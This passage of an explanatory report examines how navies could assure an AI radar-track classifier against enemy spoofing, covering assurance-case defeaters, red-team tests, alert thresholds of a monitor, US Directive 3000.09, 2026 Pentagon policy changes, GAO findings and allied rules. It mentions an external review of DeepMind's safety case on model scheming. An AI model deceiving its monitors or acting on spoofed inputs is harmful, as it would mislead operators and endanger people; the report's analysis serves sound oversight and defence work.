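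The strict rule belongs to Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Bloomfield and Rushby that also provides for doubts engineers cannot resolve. According to *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), engineers try to resolve every defeater, and somebody must accept those that remain before the case is complete. Without this provision, the one open doubt here would leave the top claim unsupported, and no classifier that faces an enemy could ever pass. For the ship, the person who accepts the doubt should probably be a commander who answers for a mistaken shot, not the company selling the classifier.

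### Confidence in the system and in the argument

*E-LENS* (2025) quotes a definition of confidence in an assurance case as certainty that the case is well structured and correct, which is different from confidence that the system will work. Engineers may have a poor argument for an excellent classifier, for example because they tested it on its own training tracks, and they can also argue soundly that a mediocre classifier is good enough for a narrow purpose.

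In the ship's case, the two limits on ordinary accuracy and the one on attacks each hold with 95 per cent confidence. The top claim depends on all three, and the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 15 per cent. To have 95 per cent confidence in all three together, the engineers would need to see no failures in tests on about 80 hostile tracks, 203 harmless tracks and 11 attacks.

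More tests do not correct a mistake in the reasoning, such as treating tracks from the same flight as independent. Suppose an argument gives 95 per cent confidence in a claim, but there is a one-in-ten chance that it contains such a mistake. If the claim is only 50 per cent likely to be true when the argument is mistaken, confidence in the claim falls to 90.5 per cent.

Researchers have not agreed on how to measure confidence in an argument. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* describes one proposal, which is to count the share of known defeaters that engineers have resolved. The ship's case might score three out of four. A team that searched harder and resolved 17 out of 20 would have three unresolved defeaters instead of one, but quite possibly a better case. A team could also raise its score by listing and resolving trivial defeaters. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous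 Systems* (2021) calls calculating confidence "very much a research topic", and Bloomfield and Rushby argue that no single measurement can express it.

### The objection that cases become paperwork

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. The defence company BAE had developed a safety case for the aircraft only a few years earlier. According to *DesCert* (2022), that case drew attention away from the simple requirement to keep fuel and ignition sources apart everywhere except in the combustion chamber. The official review, quoted in *Ethical Assurance* (2021), found that drawing up the case had become "essentially a paperwork and 'tick-box' exercise".

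Critics think assurance cases invite confirmation bias. Their writers usually work for an organisation that wants approval and are asked to show that the system is acceptable, so they tend to look for supporting evidence. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists this bias among the main criticisms, along with a lack of guidance on building good arguments. Greenblatt, a critic of safety cases for advanced AI, says developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) replies that a proper case does collect evidence about risks throughout development, and that critics are describing "paper safety", in which a document merely confirms a decision.

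That reply defends well-made cases, but it doesn't show that navies and their suppliers will produce them. There is little evidence on this. *Ethical Assurance* notes that the accidents in question are too rare for good statistics on whether safety cases prevent them.

One remedy is to have outsiders look for flaws in the case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review in which six people spent about four person-months on a safety case that Google DeepMind had published for one of its AI models. The case relied on the assumption that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers found no proper evidence for this and offered counterexamples, including a faulty software update by the company CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million computers. But they had little contact with the developer and could not tell whether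 it had used the case in deciding to deploy the model. Similar reviewers of the ship's case would probably first examine its assumption that the enemy manipulates at most 10 per cent of harmless tracks.

Appointing a critic does not guarantee real criticism. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) warns that an organisation with an "official dissident" may treat criticism as just another step in its process. The ship's reviewers would need the power to withhold approval and careers that do not depend on granting it.

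Engineers can also reduce their own bias by looking for problems first. *Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases* (2017) builds the argument on an earlier search for hazards, and *Assurance 2.0* (2020) requires a systematic search for defeaters. Gohar and colleagues propose a standard card for each defeater that records who found it, where it applies, how serious it is, what risk remains and what should reopen the question. They warn that poor records let people game audits and create false confidence. They have tried the cards in two case studies but have not yet tested them with users. For the untested pattern, a card would at least record that the doubt was still open when a commander accepted it.

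### When approval should lapse

An argument about a deceiving enemy becomes less reliable with time, even if the classifier stays the same. The reviewers of DeepMind's case recommend that developers state and justify how long a case is valid, and explain what observed behaviour would invalidate it. Kapusta and colleagues call for reassessment at regular intervals, after major changes and when someone identifies an unexpected risk. The rules for the fictional ship could be as follows.

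| Event | Who has to notice | Effect on approval |
|---|---|---|
| Radar or IFF fails its check, or conditions leave the tested range | Automatic checks and the monitor | The label disappears at once |
| Fewer than half of unidentified tracks are hostile | Commander's staff | Suspended until the estimate changes |
| A confirmed spoof or an unusual number of alerts | The ship or another unit | Suspended in that sector |
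| New classifier or sensor software | Engineers | Suspended until the new version passes the tests |
| Captured equipment or a leaked model | Intelligence staff | Reviewed, and suspended if the red team had no copy |
| Six months since the last red-team exercise | Nobody, since the date is fixed | Ends unless renewed |

The engineers have to decide how many alerts count as unusual. The monitor normally flags about 5 in 100 harmless tracks. If the enemy manipulates a tenth of those tracks with 80 per cent success, the monitor flags about 12. A rule that suspends approval after ten alerts in 100 harmless tracks would suspend it needlessly about 3 per cent of the time and would catch about three-quarters of such campaigns. A lower threshold would catch more campaigns, but would also make it easier for an enemy to take a good classifier out of use by provoking alerts.

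Most of these rules depend on someone noticing the event, and the watch on the Gettysburg did not know its IFF had failed. Gohar and colleagues add that automatic systems for updating a case respond only to triggers someone specified in advance. A fixed end date also covers changes nobody foresaw or noticed, though it may come months after them.

### Fixed standards and trial use

In certification to a fixed standard, an authority decides in advance which tests or working methods to require, and a product passes or fails. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes one such scheme for machine-learning processes, run by the French testing laboratory LNE. Certification is easier to check than an open-ended argument, makes products comparable, and stops suppliers from choosing criteria that suit them.

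Certification against a standard is weak against an enemy who may be able to read the standard too and look for attacks it leaves out. The *White paper* says that a certification argument built only on tests in the best conditions will not hold once engineers assume an adversary. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) lists as faulty the argument that a drone is safe because it "passed all standard safety tests". A certificate can still serve as evidence in an assurance case, for example that the supplier kept its test data separate from its training data.

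Trial use builds trust through experience. Hawkins and colleagues describe *shadow deployment*, in which the new system runs in its real surroundings while people keep using an established one. On a ship, the classifier would label tracks for some months while the crew worked without it. This would provide excellent evidence of its accuracy under ordinary conditions in those waters. A later trial with the labels visible would best show how the crew uses them.

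A trial without spoofing gives no evidence that the classifier can resist spoofing. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* rejects a similar claim, that a drone is safe because its last 100 flights went well. Even without an enemy, 100 flights with no failures show only that the failure rate is probably below about 3 per cent.

Experience with the classifier will probably influence a crew more than the written argument for relying on it, which few of them have read. After the classifier has worked well for three months, an officer may trust its labels in every sector, although the argument covers only one. The display therefore has to show whether the argument's conditions hold for each track, because nobody will have time to look them up once the track is approaching.

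## What do armed forces require before operators may rely on such a system?

An assurance case protects a crew only if someone with authority has to approve it before the crew may act on the classifier's labels. The main published American rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023). The directive requires both testing against an enemy who adapts, and training on what an enemy might do to the system. But it sets no pass mark for the tests, and it exempts fast defensive systems from the highest level of review.

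### Directive 3000.09

The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. Once activated, an autonomous system can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous system may find, track and identify potential targets, but it engages only those an operator has selected. Designers of both must let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not require a person to approve every shot. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written about the previous version, notes that the policy neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a "human in the loop". The 2023 text doesn't contain that phrase either.

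On the destroyer guarding the carrier, the system would be semi-autonomous if the classifier only displayed a label, and autonomous if the ship fired unless someone vetoed it. Three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous system before formal development and again before forces start using it. Neither version would need their approval, because the directive exempts semi-autonomous systems. It also exempts operator-supervised autonomous systems that defend a crewed ship or a base against "time-critical or saturation attacks", provided that the targets are equipment.

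The exemption is understandable, because a crew may have no other way to stop a sea-skimming missile. But the crews with the least time to question a label may therefore be using systems that fewer outsiders have examined. The exemption also relies on operators being able to stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", as the directive's definition requires. They could hardly stop the first shot at a sea-skimming missile, though they might stop a second.

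All these systems must go through realistic testing, whether or not they need senior approval. The tests and other measures must provide "sufficient confidence" that a system will work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The armed services must design any AI in the system to withstand "adversarial attacks and spoofing". The directive lists spoofing and decoys as causes of failure, alongside software errors and malfunctions, so a successful deception counts as a system failure even though the enemy caused it.

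Paul Scharre of the think tank CNAS (2023) noted that the earlier version required these measures to "ensure" such performance, and called the new wording softer. The new wording is also more realistic for a classifier that an enemy may deceive, but the directive does not quantify "sufficient". In the ship's assurance case, eight failed red-team attacks were enough under one assumption about the enemy and 59 were necessary under another, and the directive does not specify which assumption a navy should use. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) adds procedures for testing AI-enabled systems.

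The services must also certify that they have trained their operators and review the training periodically. Operators and commanders must understand a system's limitations, "including as a result of possible adversary actions". The Patriot crews of 2003, whose training neglected false alarms, would probably not have met this standard. An officer who learns in a classroom that spoofing is possible can still accept a spoofed label at sea. The directive does not require anyone to measure how often crews follow wrong labels, so a service could comply without evidence that its operators' trust matches the system's reliability.

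If an approved system's algorithms or the enemy's expected countermeasures change substantially, senior officials must review the system again. For systems exempt from senior approval, the services must still monitor whether changes in the system or its surroundings call for more tests. Testers must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the AI with new data, which would help a navy respond to a newly discovered way to deceive it.

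In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review but not the testing rules. Human Rights Watch (2023) wants the department to limit its use of waivers and make its reviews transparent, and notes that the directive does not apply to the CIA. The directive also does not apply to systems that are not weapons, so targeting software such as Maven may fall outside it, even though a spoofed image could add a false entry to the target list.

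### Whether the directive is still current

In June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg article. That would put the deadline in early September. The Pentagon seems not to have published a replacement by the start of December, so the 2023 directive remains the latest public text. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the directive's definitions, because people disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means.

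The Pentagon may also have revised the directive without announcing it, as it did with its targeting doctrine in April 2026. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg article republished by NDTV, reports that the new doctrine envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says that humans currently initiate them. A Pentagon official replied that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". Both statements can be true if the doctrine describes future systems and the official meant current ones. But ships already have automatic modes that can fire without a separate human order, so the official's assurance covers every existing weapon only if switching on the mode counts as the decision.

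### What changed in 2026

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 put speed first. War on the Rocks reports that the strategy created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements that are not set by statute. Directive 3000.09 is department policy, not law, so the board may be able to waive its testing rules. There seems to be no public record of the board doing so for a weapon.

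The strategy also requires the department to adopt frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, within 30 days of their release. A ship's classifier does one task and stays the same until engineers replace it, so a test of it can remain informative for months if the enemy learns nothing new. A general-purpose model, by contrast, does many tasks, and its developer may replace it every few months. In the Iran campaign, American staffs used one such model, Claude, through Maven to generate and prioritise targets.

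General-purpose models and classifiers also make different errors. War on the Rocks cites HalluLens, a benchmark on which frontier models gave invented answers to roughly 27 to 85 per cent of short factual questions. Those figures don't measure how often a radar classifier mistakes a jet for a drone. The errors could combine, though, if a general-purpose model wrote a targeting recommendation based on a classifier's spoofed label. A staff officer reading the fluent text and precise coordinates might never see how doubtful the original label was.

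Cuts to the Pentagon's independent test office affect both kinds of system. Under the directive, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation judges whether weapons on the office's oversight list have met testing standards, including under possible enemy action. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office's staff cut by about half, with seven days to make the change, according to War on the Rocks. The office has since removed nearly 100 programmes from its list. The services must still test those programmes, but the people judging the results are now more likely to work for the organisation that wants the weapon.

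In September 2026 Hegseth signed a memo to speed up approval of defences against drones, a threat the destroyer's classifier would have to recognise. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* explains that commanders should now weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. If tests point to a low or manageable risk, officials will issue interim or time-limited approvals while others finish the paperwork. Officials must also use test results that another service or agency has accepted when commanders face the same threat. The memo does not change the rules on when to fire. Hegseth issued a corrected version in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

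Reusing test results saves time when two bases face the same model of drone. If the enemy uses spoofing, it is harder to tell whether two threats are the same, because a drone that looks unchanged may be carrying a new transmitter. The services may repeat a weapons safety review of the same system in the same use only if a material change creates new risk. A new enemy tactic can therefore prompt another review only if officials treat it as such a change.

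Congress may also change who does the testing. The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence authorisation bill for fiscal year 2027 would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own operational test authority, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The provision was only in the Senate's version. Hegseth is planning a similar command through Project Agincourt, with a target date of 1 October 2027, and a memo from the project's leaders has since set nearer deadlines (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Testers inside such a command would know well how crews use a classifier, but they would work for the organisation that wants to use it.

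### The case for speed and the critics' reply

Supporters of faster adoption point first to the enemy's progress. The April doctrine says the pace of future war and rivals' advances in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". Supporters also consider waiting dangerous, because crews without a classifier make mistakes too and drone attacks continue during a review. The counter-drone memo is based on this reasoning. War on the Rocks, which is critical of the strategy, says that certifying a system as secure enough for a government network can take 12 to 18 months, and that many of the barriers were long overdue for removal.

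It objects that the Pentagon has removed barriers without building the means to evaluate what it adopts. The June memorandum made assurance one of its four pillars and ordered standardised testing methods, but named no office to lead assurance and directed no funding to it. The department then missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects.

War on the Rocks adds that rushed evaluation defeats its own purpose, because operators bypass systems they do not trust, but it also warns that articulate recommendations will make operators defer too much. Both could happen in different units, but the experiments described earlier better support the worry about deference. Holbrook and colleagues' participants often deferred to a robot whose advice was random. Crews might therefore be willing to use a classifier that nobody has tested properly.

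How much testing is worth the delay depends partly on how soon anyone would notice a failure. In the game described earlier, a crew that fires on reliable labels loses 285 fewer points a month than a crew without a classifier. If the enemy manipulates the classifier, the crew loses 456 more points a month than a crew without one. Suppose a red-team test takes three months and always finds a weakness if one exists. If the classifier is sound, waiting for the test means losing 855 more points. If it is weak and the navy skips the test, the crew loses an extra 5,472 points over a year, assuming the enemy manipulates it every month and nobody notices. On these figures, the navy should test first if the chance of a weakness is above about 14 per cent.

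If the navy noticed the manipulation and withdrew the classifier after three months, skipping the test would lose only 1,368 points, and the break-even chance would rise to about 38 per cent. Fast approval is therefore easier to justify when someone closely monitors the system in use.

### The Government Accountability Office's findings

In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found gaps in the Pentagon's handling of AI, including in monitoring. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* counts 378 uses of AI that the Pentagon had reported by February. The auditors surveyed officials about ten selected uses, including automatic target recognition. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor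 their project after deployment. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and six said their teams had identified risks in using the AI in operations.

Ten projects cannot show how common these problems are among all 378, and some of the ten were at an early stage. Identifying a risk can also be a sign of careful work. The answers about monitoring are more worrying, because the directive requires monitoring for any weapon it covers.

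The Responsible AI Division, which should help these teams, had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the others. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI were incomplete in April. A working council on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four parts of the department said more collaboration could have eased problems they had during that time.

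GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on staffing. The department agreed with both, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. An earlier GAO report found that the department's personnel plan did not consistently address its need for AI staff. A service that wants help testing a classifier against deception will therefore find few people to ask. This does not show that any particular classifier is unsafe, because the division provides guidance and the services carry it out.

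The department's 2022 plan presents trust mainly as a way to speed the adoption of AI. In GAO's summary, responsible AI builds trust to overcome "uncertainty and hesitancy". That aim is reasonable when people avoid a dependable system, but an officer whose classifier is under attack should hesitate. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology describes something closer to calibrated trust. He told Military Times that service members need to understand a system's limitations and recognise when delegating a decision to it may be inappropriate.

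### Britain, NATO and Japan

Britain's Ministry of Defence issued its main rules on AI, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936), in November 2024. They put into practice five ethical principles that the ministry adopted in 2022. One requires AI systems to be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure, which gives testers a reason to try deceiving them. Another requires the relevant people to have an appropriate understanding of the systems and their outputs, which for a ship's crew should include how the classifier fails. The principles themselves do not specify an adversarial test or require evidence that operators' trust matches the system's reliability.

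NATO's 2021 principles of responsible use commit its members to testing the safety, security and robustness of AI within well-defined uses and throughout its life. The wording is close to the American principle of reliability, which Directive 3000.09 reproduces. The NATO principles also call for appropriate interaction between people and machines, but set no standard for operators' trust. NATO relies partly on its members' own certification procedures, so a crew that receives a "hostile" label from an allied ship over a datalink may depend on tests that its own navy did not run.

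Japan's Ministry of Defense published guidelines for AI in defence equipment in June 2025. They sort projects into high and low risk, and high-risk projects go through a legal and policy review, then a technical one. The technical requirements include reliability, safety and operators' understanding of the system. These requirements allow for adversarial tests and training on failures, but a project could show that operators understand a classifier without measuring whether they rely on it at the right times.

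### Measuring trust before deployment

In 2023 Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute and the Pentagon's research and engineering office set up the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation. The centre develops methods for judging whether an AI system is trustworthy and whether its operators' trust matches what the system can do. Questionnaires are unlikely to be enough for this. In Wilson and colleagues' study of drone operators, two standard questionnaires showed no difference in trust between operators with the better aid and those with the worse one.

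A navy could instead set a standard for what crews do. In the earlier firing example, a crew that rejected 5 per cent of correct "hostile" labels had to catch at least 52 per cent of the false ones before it could act on the rest. A crew could show that it meets each limit, with 95 per cent confidence, by accepting all of 59 correct labels in an exercise and rejecting at least 15 of 20 spoofed ones. This assumes that the crew judges each label separately and does not start rejecting everything after a few obvious fakes.

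The exercise would have to give crews the same outside evidence they would have at sea, such as a working link to the carrier. If a quarter of the labels are false, as in this example, crews will soon learn to be suspicious. Testers could hide the spoofed labels among many more correct ones, but a realistic exercise would then take much longer. The American directive and the British and NATO principles contain no such requirement.

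### Spoofing in a crisis between states

A wrong label can also have consequences far beyond the ship. RAND Europe's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a study for the British foreign ministry, examines how attacks on military AI could affect credibility, escalation, trust and attribution. RAND points out that research on AI and strategic stability has mostly considered systems that work, and that proposals for governing military AI rarely address what happens when someone disrupts those systems.

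Suppose the destroyer shoots down a neutral country's patrol aircraft because the classifier labelled it "hostile". The ship's government may not know for days whether the classifier made an ordinary error or was spoofed, either by the enemy or by a third state hoping to widen the war. The government may attack the wrong country if it retaliates immediately, but if it waits, the neutral country may conclude that the shooting was deliberate.

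Even a government that has identified the cause may struggle to convince anyone. To prove that someone deceived the classifier, it may have to reveal how the deception worked, which would help the next attacker. Without proof, the neutral country has little reason to believe an excuse that any navy could use after a mistake. Records of what the sensors received and what the classifier returned would help investigators if the ship's government was willing to share them.

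Allies who learn that an enemy can spoof one navy's classifier might also give less weight to the labels that navy's ships send them. They may be right to do so, but in a raid they would be slower to act on a correct warning from those ships.
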